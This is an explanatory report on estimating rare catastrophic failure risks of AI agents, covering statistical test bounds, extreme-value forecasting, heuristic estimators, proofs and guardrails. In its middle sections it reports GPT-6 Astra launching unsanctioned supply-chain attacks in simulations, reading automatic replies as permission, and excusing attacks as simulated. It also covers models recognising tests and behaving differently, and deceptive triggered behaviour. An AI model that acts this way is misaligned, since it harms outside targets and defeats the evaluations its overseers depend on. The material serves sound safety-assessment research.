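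For 3,000 clean tests and 100,000 future tasks, that value is about 1 in 28,000. A fault of this size has a 90% chance of passing the tests unnoticed and a 97% chance of causing an intrusion in the year. The worst-case answer to the example question is then 8.8%. Before the tests it was 10%, the engineer's original doubt, because an intrusion requires the fault. The 3,000 tests have hardly reduced that doubt.

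The table gives the worst-case chance of a serious intrusion in the next 100,000 tasks for other starting points.

| Prior confidence that the fault is absent | No tests | 3,000 clean tests | 100,000 clean tests | 1,000,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 46% | 17% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.8% | 2.6% | 0.37% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.87% | 0.25% | 0.035% |

Tests begin to help once there are about as many of them as there will be tasks. With 90% prior confidence, about 340,000 tests without a failure bring the worst-case probability of failure down to 1%, compared with 30 million for the zero-failure bound. The smaller number is enough only if the 90% confidence is justified.

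In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the gain looks even larger. With 95% prior confidence, n hours of testing without a failure make another 10n hours without a critical failure likely, ten times as many as the tests alone would suggest. By the formula above, the worst-case chance of a failure in those 10n hours is 3.6%. It was already at most 5% before testing, so here too most of the assurance comes from the prior confidence.

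Bloomfield and Rushby combine this method with a gradual release, which they call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type needs to be safe for perhaps 100,000 hours in its first year, when few are flying, and 10,000 hours of testing can support that. The first year's clean record then supports the second year. Similarly, the company could give the example agent only 3,000 tasks at first, after its 3,000 clean tests. With 90% prior confidence, the worst-case risk for this first stage is 2.6%. If the agent then does all 100,000 tasks, the total worst-case risk is still 8.8%, so a gradual release makes the year safer only if the company acts on early warnings.

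The approach is hard to apply to AI because the prior confidence must come from a thorough understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. The record of an earlier version is a poor substitute for that understanding. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, carrying over such data is probably infeasible for machine-learning components because nobody can explain how the new version differs.

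It is also unclear whether an AI agent can be free of the fault in the sense the formula requires. Agents built on language models usually choose their words and commands partly at random, so the probability of a dangerous command may be very small but never zero. If the engineer is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million, rather than zero, the worst case rises modestly, from 8.8% to about 9.7%.

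A single intrusion during testing would also undo the calculation. It would prove that the fault exists, and because the engineer has said nothing about how bad the fault might be, the worst case would be that the agent fails almost every time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) offers a solution for assessors who can state prior beliefs about at least three ranges of failure rates. Further operation without failures can then rebuild their confidence.

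### Extrapolating from near misses

A clean test is recorded as a success even if the agent came close to doing something dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover this missing information by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is how likely the model is to produce a certain bad output in response. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually pass a single test. If many queries have small probabilities, the pattern among the largest ones can show how high the largest is likely to be when users send far more queries.

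The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and look at the ten highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line at the top end. The researchers fit that line,

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

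and extend it to find the score that only 1 query in n would exceed. They then convert the score back into a probability.

For the example agent, engineers could take 1,000 test tasks and choose a telltale command, such as one that logs in to an unapproved server. They would then calculate the probability that the agent writes that command at a certain point in each task. In the table, the first two values are invented measurements and the last two come from extending the line.

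| Riskiest task in | Probability of the command |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

If the agent ran each of the 1,000 tasks once, it would almost certainly never write the command. But over 100,000 tasks, the line implies about a 12% chance that the agent writes it at least once, and the ten riskiest tasks account for more than half of that chance. The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the probabilities of the riskiest sampled tasks. If the riskiest task in 1,000 had a probability of 1 in 30,000, the forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 would fall from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 300.

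Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Forecasts that are too low lead developers to think a model is safer than it is.

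They also forecast the chance that a specific harmful output appears at least once, the measure closest to the example question. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. An error of that size would turn the example agent's 12% into anything from 0.6% to more than 90%. The method is better for identifying behaviours that will probably appear than for distinguishing a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

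In another experiment, the team asked a model multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used 100,000 sets of instructions, such as one telling the model to act as a health assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by only 5 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

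For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of a fixed piece of text directly from the model, which is quick. An intrusion usually takes many commands and can be carried out in many ways. Measuring probabilities near 1 in a million by running whole tasks would take millions of runs per task. Measuring the probability of the telltale command avoids those runs, but an agent can break in without using that command, or use it and still fail to get in. Some researchers instead try to estimate such probabilities from the network's internals.

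Jones and colleagues made forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test set, with test and deployment queries from the same source. They did not study what happens when real users ask for different things, or when attackers change their requests after seeing how the model responds.

### When tests differ from real work

All these calculations assume that tests resemble use. Bloomfield and Rushby write that meeting this assumption, even for an ordinary program with a modest reliability target, requires engineers to draw test tasks at random from a correct description of real use, reproduce the real environment and recognise every failure. Engineers also have to show that the future will be like the past, which may not hold after a software update or as stored data builds up.

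Some departures from these conditions change the bound in a simple way. If the program that checks the example agent's logs misses half of all serious intrusions, 3,000 apparently clean tests give an upper bound of 0.2% on their rate instead of 0.1%.

Dependence between tests can cause a larger error. Suppose the engineers write 30 task templates and produce 100 versions of each by changing names and file paths. If the agent either fails on all versions of a template or on none, they have in effect run only 30 tests. The bound is then about 9.5%, not the 0.1% they would report by treating all 3,000 runs as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Conservative Bayesian inference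 can account for doubt about independence, but it gives a more cautious result.

Reproducing the environment is difficult even for specialists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network to see whether models could break into it on request. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run. But a mistake in the router's settings gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended, no security staff were watching, and the network had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. These differences probably made the attack easier, but a larger budget or human guidance could have made the models even more successful, so it is hard to say how the results would change in a real company.

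### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an aircraft engine, an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and act differently, which makes the test unrepresentative even if the task is realistic. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that a model's rate of recognising evaluations rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

The effect on the zero-failure bound depends on which tests the model recognises. If the example agent recognises a random 20% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those, the other 2,400 still put an upper bound of 0.125% on its failure rate in ordinary work. But suppose only 30 of the tests gave the agent a chance to intrude, and it recognised all 30 because an unlocked server in a tidy network looked staged. The 3,000 clean results would then give no information about what it does when it finds a server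 that is really unlocked.

Hiding the signs is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a closed test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that Astra sometimes justified attacking outside targets on the grounds that they were simulated. This may raise the measured failure rate above the rate in real use, whereas a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test lowers the measured rate. An analyst who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't correct the figure.

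What a model writes about a test is also weak evidence of why it acted. Astra correctly identified some errors in the simulation, but it wrote that a file fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. Souly and colleagues think the model may have used the idea of a simulation as an excuse for an attack that had some other cause. Their tools for finding remarks about the test missed some, because Astra's written reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models.

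### The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

Souly and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target uses. They gave models a difficult hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and people that the tested model dealt with, so no attack could reach anyone. The team switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity.

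Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the still older GPT-5.5. Many runs ended before the model had completed an earlier step, such as solving a website's sign-up CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

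The result of zero attacks for GPT-5.5 calls for the same caution as any other series of tests without failures. Souly and colleagues ran that model on fewer scenarios. If they had made 50 independent runs, zero attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, close to Sol's 6.3%.

The team asked an AI model to write 100 scenarios and told it what kinds of situation were likely to lead Astra to attack someone. The 29.2% rate is therefore the probability of an attack in a situation of that kind with no classifiers, not the share of all Astra's tasks in which it attacks someone. To estimate the risk in use, an analyst also needs to know how often such situations arise and how often other safeguards stop the attack.

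Suppose the example agent behaved like Astra and met one such situation in its year, and its network filter stopped three out of four attempts. The chance that an attack got through would be 29.2% × 0.25, or 7.3%. With ten such situations, it would be 53%. The simulation provides the 29.2% but does not estimate how many such situations the agent would meet.

The wording of the instructions also greatly changed the result. On the ten scenarios that had most often led to trouble in early testing, Astra delivered malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs, or about 8%. The company should copy this easy precaution, but it does not remove the risk. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best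 judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks, so an agent that works unsupervised could be riskier than the same agent with someone available to reply.

The two newer models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 and 73. Both rankings can be correct, because Astra may be safer than Sol in ordinary work but more dangerous when it is stuck on a hacking exercise and has a way out.

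The example agent's maintenance work resembles OpenAI's coding tasks more than AISI's exercises. At Astra's rate of 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, the agent would be flagged about 63 times a year. Not all of these flags would be for serious intrusions, but one of the flagged actions, extracting a service credential and using it to read Slack messages, might well count as one. An assessor should therefore not treat the OpenAI result as reassuring just because it favours the newer model.

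Unauthorised attacks have also happened outside simulations. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and found that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. This makes it hard to dismiss the later results as a product of the simulation. But it was still a hacking exercise, so 10 in 122 is no better than 29.2% as an estimate of the rate during software maintenance.

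## Heuristic arguments, proofs and the assumptions they need

An agent can pass every test its developers have time to run if it recognises tests or fails only once in a billion tasks. Some researchers therefore try to predict what an AI system will do from its internal structure. The strictest method is mathematical proof. A heuristic argument is less strict and gives a best estimate of a quantity, which a later argument can overturn.

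### Estimating a failure that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without having to find an input that causes one. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. A program called a catastrophe detector flags an output only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the system shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a flag is

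(10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to find this out. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times as high.

The Center starts from a presumption of independence: it treats two quantities as independent until someone finds an argument that they are not. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about statements they can't yet prove. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a 1971 heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem, made more than twenty years before anyone proved it.

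In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, could apply this rule in general. Their main open problem is to find one that accepts sound arguments but not spurious ones. This matters for safety because a developer could otherwise supply only the arguments that lower the estimated risk.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also requires that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. If it estimates a risk at 1%, but its own calculations imply that the next argument will raise the estimate to 3% on average, the estimate should have been 3% from the start.

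### A formula with three clauses

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* includes a case small enough to check by hand. Five variables, x₁ to x₅, are each true or false with equal probability. A formula is satisfied if all three of these clauses are true:

- x₁ or not x₃ or x₄
- not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅
- x₂ or not x₄ or x₅

Each clause is false for only one of the eight combinations of its three variables, so it is true with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, the formula would be satisfied with probability (7/8)³, or 67.0%. In fact, 20 of the 32 possible combinations (62.5%) satisfy it.

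The estimate is too high because the clauses share variables. The first clause can be false only if x₄ is false, and the third only if x₄ is true, so they are never both false. The same holds for the other two pairs, because of x₃ and x₂. Since no two clauses can be false at once, the chance that one of them is false is 3 × 1/8, or 37.5%, and the chance that all three are true is exactly 62.5%. The presumption of independence gave a first estimate, and examining the shared variables corrected it without the need to list all 32 combinations.

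The Center also describes a correction that makes a separate estimate for each possible number of true variables. It helps when most of the variables in the clauses appear with "not", or most appear without it. In this formula, four appear with "not" and five without, and the method gives 67.0% again. Someone has to find the right piece of structure, and they can't tell from the 67.0% estimate that a piece is missing.

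Neural networks are much harder to analyse than this formula. One approach describes the distribution of a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes, one layer at a time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains the general method, which alternates between calculating a step exactly and simplifying the description to keep it manageable. The simplifications can discard important information. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and compares the two answers, which always match. An estimator that can't analyse the function treats the answers as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match. For forty such comparisons, each using a different function, it would estimate the chance that they all match at about one in a trillion,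 even though they always do.

The Center calls its estimators "mechanistic" because they never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a system's average output over its 2ⁿ possible inputs is 0, but someone tries a hundred inputs and the output is 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for large n, unless someone supplies a structural reason for the hundred results. This would be an odd way to judge an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a model that may behave well only when it recognises a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

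### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a language model ranks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one. They used models with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no cases.

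Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that tend to produce the token, test those more often than they would normally occur, and correct for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability of an input and q(x) its probability in the altered sample, each success counts as

p(x) / q(x).

Suppose 1 in 1,000,000 of the example agent's tasks contains a leaked password. The engineers test 10,000 tasks, half of which contain one, and the agent makes 50 serious intrusions, all with a leaked password. Each intrusion counts as 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.000002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100 million tasks. At that rate, the risk for the year is 0.1%. But if something the engineers didn't include in the tests, such as an expired certificate, also triggers intrusions, the estimate leaves out that part of the risk. The engineers also need to know how often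 leaked passwords appear in real tasks.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or outputs, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the token, so they don't require an input that produces it. One of them, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It then combines every part that favours the token with every remainder, which turns 65,000 recorded activations into more than four billion artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent.

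Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. This was a setback for the Center's approach because importance sampling still had to find inputs that cause the rare output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how the methods were compared. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p of a true probability q by

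q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

Wu and Hilton use a score where 0 is perfect, an estimate ten times too low gets 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Nobody would have those probabilities for a real rare failure. Parulekar and Liu instead use a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

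They also propose a method that works on activations in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the token, makes new variations of them, and repeats this until some produce the token. If it keeps a tenth of them each round, nine rounds are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. The method does not assume that the parts are independent, but it still relies on a fitted distribution of activations.

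When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. If underestimates are penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. A company deciding whether to release the example agent might prefer that bias, but the bias doesn't make the estimates accurate. The tests also involved only a single token, which is far simpler than an intrusion.

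### Networks before training

In May 2026, the Center reported its clearest success against sampling, on simple untrained networks whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output without running the network on any input. The algorithm tracks the mean and spread of the activations from layer to layer, along with measures of how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

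For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the algorithm in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was about a thousandfold for networks with two hidden layers, but the most detailed versions of the algorithm did worse than sampling on networks with eight.

The algorithm did especially well on rare events. The researchers gave it about as much arithmetic as it takes to run the network on 5,695 random inputs. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, that many samples have only a 1% chance of including even one case. The algorithm's typical error for events this rare was less than 30% of the true probability.

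The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that even for these networks, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, despite needing less arithmetic, because the researchers did not optimise them for the hardware. A larger problem is that training gives a network structure that random weights lack. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Center accepts that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its risk.

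*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of work at the Alignment Research Center, explains why analysing the finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does with each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, analysing them after training would be hopeless. The Center hopes to solve this problem by recording structure as it forms during training. The researcher admits that the team does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

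This approach cannot yet answer the example question. Its advantage is that researchers can measure progress, because on small networks they can compare every estimate with the true value.

### Compact proofs

A compact proof shows that a particular network reaches at least a certain accuracy on a stated set of inputs, and requires less computation than checking every input. Unlike a heuristic estimate, the result can't be wrong if the proof is valid and its premises hold.

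In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on one-layer transformers, small versions of the networks behind language models, which they trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can still check them all. The researchers used their understanding of how the networks worked to write 102 shorter proof strategies, and applied them to networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but the guarantees were stronger when the researchers understood the network better.

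The main obstacle was that small, unexplained effects added up. Suppose a network's main mechanism always scores the right answer at least 3 points above every other answer, and three unexplained effects can each reduce that lead. If each can reduce it by at most 0.8 points, the total reduction is at most 2.4, and the right answer always scores highest. If the limit is 1.2 points each, the total could reach 3.6, and the proof fails, even if the three effects never reach their limits together.

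A heuristic estimator would still give an answer here by assuming that the three effects are independent and evenly spread between −1.2 and 1.2. Under that assumption, the network makes a mistake on at most about 0.26% of inputs. This estimate is more useful than a failed proof if the effects really are independent, but if they always move together, the figure rises to about 8%.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, published in 2025, later gave a strong guarantee on another small problem. It studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. The proof took about 30% of the time needed to check every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks the researchers trained.

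The example agent would need a much stronger guarantee. A guarantee of 95% accuracy would allow 5,000 failures in 100,000 tasks, whereas a 1% risk for the year requires a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million. Someone would also have to define the tasks mathematically and state which outputs count as correct. Unlike picking the largest number, maintaining a customer's software has no obvious definition of a correct answer.

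### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a wider framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof or another checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

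For the example agent, the world model might describe the customers' servers, accounts and connections. The specification might forbid any login to a server not on an approved list. The verifier would have to show that no command the agent can issue leads to such a login, or put an upper limit on the probability that one does.

The proposal grades each part by the level of assurance it could give. The table paraphrases the levels for world models and applies them to the example agent.

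| Level | World model | For the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None is stated | The company relies on what the agent learned in training |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't inspect | An AI model plays the part of customers' servers |
| 2 | An AI system generates explicit causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have made | Engineers check that the generated models include known types of network |
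| 3 | Experts fully audit the explicit causal models | Engineers examine every account and connection in the model |
| 4 | A proof shows that the model correctly simplifies the laws of physics | The guarantee covers even the servers' electronics |
| 5 | No world model is needed, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | The agent is safe on any network |

The scale for specifications runs from no specification to one that captures everything people might want in every situation. The scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative guarantee to a formal proof, with tests and probabilistic limits in between.

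A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. A formal proof about a simulator that no one can inspect shows only that the agent is safe in the simulator. The specification can also fail, because an agent that reads a stranger's files on an approved server commits a serious intrusion without breaking the rule about logins. The company could forbid "serious intrusions" instead, but then it would have to define permission and private data precisely enough for a proof.

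### Bengio's bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and six co-authors looked for a guarantee that covers one action at a time, because a guarantee about everything an agent might ever do may be unattainable. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes a program that would check each action an AI system proposes and reject it if the probability of harm could be too high.

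The program considers many theories of how the world works, each with a prior probability, and updates these as data arrive. It doesn't know which theory is true. It therefore looks for a cautious theory, one that the data still make plausible and that gives a high probability of harm. One way to write the bound is

P(harm if the true theory holds) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory still in use.

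The program keeps a theory in use as long as its current probability is at least δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory is on the list and the updating is exact, the chance that misleading data ever push its probability below this limit is at most δ. The bound therefore holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the data are not independent. If the data are independent and come from an unchanging source, the true theory eventually becomes more probable than any theory that makes different predictions.

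Nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory, so users have to assume a minimum. Suppose the company assumes it is at least 1% and sets δ at 5%. The program then keeps every theory with a probability of at least 0.05%. It considers three theories about the example agent. The last column gives the probability that one proposed command leads to a serious intrusion.

| Theory | Prior probability | Chance of an intrusion |
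|---|---|---|
| The agent is careful | 90% | 0.001% |
| The agent is careless | 9% | 0.1% |
| The agent takes opportunities to break in | 1% | 20% |

The average over the three theories is 0.21%, but the bound is 20%, because the third theory is still in use. If the company blocks every command with a bound above 1%, it blocks this one. It can then stage similar opportunities to test the agent. After 14 tests without an intrusion, the third theory's probability falls below 0.05%, and the bound drops to 0.1%.

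A fourth theory might be that the agent behaves well in staged situations and takes opportunities elsewhere. Clean tests would never count against this theory. If its prior probability is high enough to keep it in use, the bound stays at 20% however many tests the company runs. If the company leaves the theory out and it is true, the guarantee no longer applies. The example shows how the sufficiently broad prior that Bengio assumes can lead to the excessive caution he names as an open problem.

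Small bounds also add up over 100,000 tasks. With one permitted action per task and a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 for each, the total could reach 10% over the year. Adding 5% for the chance that the bound fails makes the answer to the example question "at most 15%", which is no better than the 11% from base rates.

The team's experiments used toy problems in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly, and the results agreed with the theory. This supports the mathematics but doesn't show that the guardrail would work for a real agent. In that case, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Bengio is optimistic because he expects more computing power to bring these estimates closer to the exact values, so the guardrail could improve as AI systems become more powerful.

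### Do powerful AI systems need proofs?

People who want proofs argue that trial and error is too dangerous when a single failure could be catastrophic. Engineers sending people to Mars can't learn by losing one crew after another, so they rely on theory to predict what will happen in conditions they have never tried. Tests of today's AI systems may also provide little evidence about later systems that understand how people train and test them, because some kinds of failure may first appear in those systems.

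Sceptics expect smaller failures with the same underlying causes to come first, so that developers can notice and correct them. This depends on whether developers correct the cause or only the symptom. GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks were discovered in a simulation, where they couldn't hurt anyone, and adding one sentence about scope prevented most of them. But nobody showed why the rest still happened, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

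Sceptics also argue that proofs about complex surroundings rest on unrealistic premises. Before engineers understood resonance, a proof that a bridge was stable would have left it out, and the bridge could still have collapsed. Supporters reply that a proof covering all forces up to a certain strength, at all relevant frequencies, would have ruled out this collapse even if its author had never heard of resonance. This is correct, and a good reason to state premises broadly. But someone still has to decide which conditions the proof must cover, and this is much easier for wind on a bridge than for the people and programs an AI agent will encounter.

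An imperfect method that is ready in time can also be more useful than a perfect one that may not be. Suppose someone has to say whether 21 coin tosses will produce more heads than tails, and can build one of two machines to observe them. The first is easy to build but misreads each toss with a probability of 1%. The second is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. The first gives the right answer about 97% of the time, and the second 75%, assuming a random guess if it isn't ready. The example supports imperfect methods when errors are independent and mostly harmless. It applies less well to an AI system that looks for the one case its overseers misread.

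Some of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The first is that building very powerful AI without something close to a proof of safety would be irresponsible, and the second is that it would almost certainly end in catastrophe. A person can accept the first and reject the second. If companies are going to release such systems anyway, the practical question is which research will reduce the risk most before they do.

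Few supporters of formal proof expect to prove that an AI system "will be beneficial", because translating that phrase into mathematics would be an informal step, open to error. They hope to prove narrower claims, such as a limit on certain kinds of mistake. Whatever the method, people would still have to judge some of its premises, as the table shows for the example agent.

| Method | What people still have to judge |
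|---|---|
| Heuristic estimate | Whether the analysis has missed an important dependence, and whether the detector recognises serious intrusions |
| Importance sampling | Whether the altered tasks include everything that triggers an intrusion, and how often those triggers occur in real work |
| Activation extrapolation | Whether the fitted distribution still holds for cases rarer than any observed |
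| Compact proof | Whether the inputs in the proof match real tasks, and whether a "correct" output is a safe one |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Whether the world model includes everything relevant, and whether the specification forbids every serious intrusion |
| Bengio's bound | Whether the true theory is on the list with at least the assumed prior probability, and whether the calculated probabilities are accurate |

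Some of these premises are easier to check than others. The company could probably prove that its network filter forwards traffic only to approved addresses, because the filter is a short program with a precise function. The filter would protect outside servers only if the agent had no other connection and couldn't change the filter, and engineers can check both conditions by inspection. Even then, the agent could still misuse an approved server. To rule that out, the company would need premises about what the agent will do once logged in, and nobody can yet check those by inspection.

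## Ranges instead of single probabilities

A single probability for the example agent's first year doesn't show how much it depends on premises nobody can yet check. Analysts can show this by giving a range of probabilities, reporting the evidence for and against an event separately, or rating the knowledge behind a single probability.

### Probability intervals

A probability interval runs from the lowest to the highest probability that an assessor considers defensible. The base-rate estimates for the example agent ran from about 4% to 20%, depending on how well the network filter works. Experts who disagree about the filter may still agree on this interval. Flage, Aven and colleagues recommend adding an interval to the exact probability when the information justifies specific limits (*Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*).

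Without such limits, an interval can be harder to give than a single number. An expert who feels that 0.3 would be arbitrary may find 0.2 and 0.5 just as arbitrary. If she gives the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, she means that the event seems more likely to her than drawing a particular ball from an urn of five, and less likely than drawing a particular ball from an urn of two. She also means that she won't be more exact. In Flage and colleagues' experience, assessors need a lot of training to think this way.

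Aven and Zio (2010), in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, describe an analysis of a standby safety system in a nuclear reactor. The analysts wanted to estimate the probability that the system's chance of failing when needed was at most 1%. Because their information about some of the parts was imprecise, they could say only that this probability lay between 21% and 61%. This range reflects the information they had, but a manager who consulted them for their expertise may still ask for their own best judgement.

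### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests that policymakers ask experts how probable a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence for it is, and how strong the evidence against it is. The last two answers give two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief is the weight of evidence for a proposition, and plausibility is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it.

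In Lohn's example, someone has seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. Only one of the six faces certainly has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. A probability estimate might be 1/3, the share of stars among the seen faces, but this assumes that the unseen faces resemble them.

Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty of a catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

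Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] can therefore both report a probability of 25%. The first thinks she knows everything relevant, and her Plausibility for a catastrophe is also 25%. The second has almost no evidence either way, and his Plausibility is 99.7%.

Lohn applies this to the two groups whose estimates of the risk of extinction stayed near 0.1% and 25% after weeks of discussion. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both groups would have the same Belief in extinction and would disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, but Lohn infers from their arguments that their Beliefs probably did differ.

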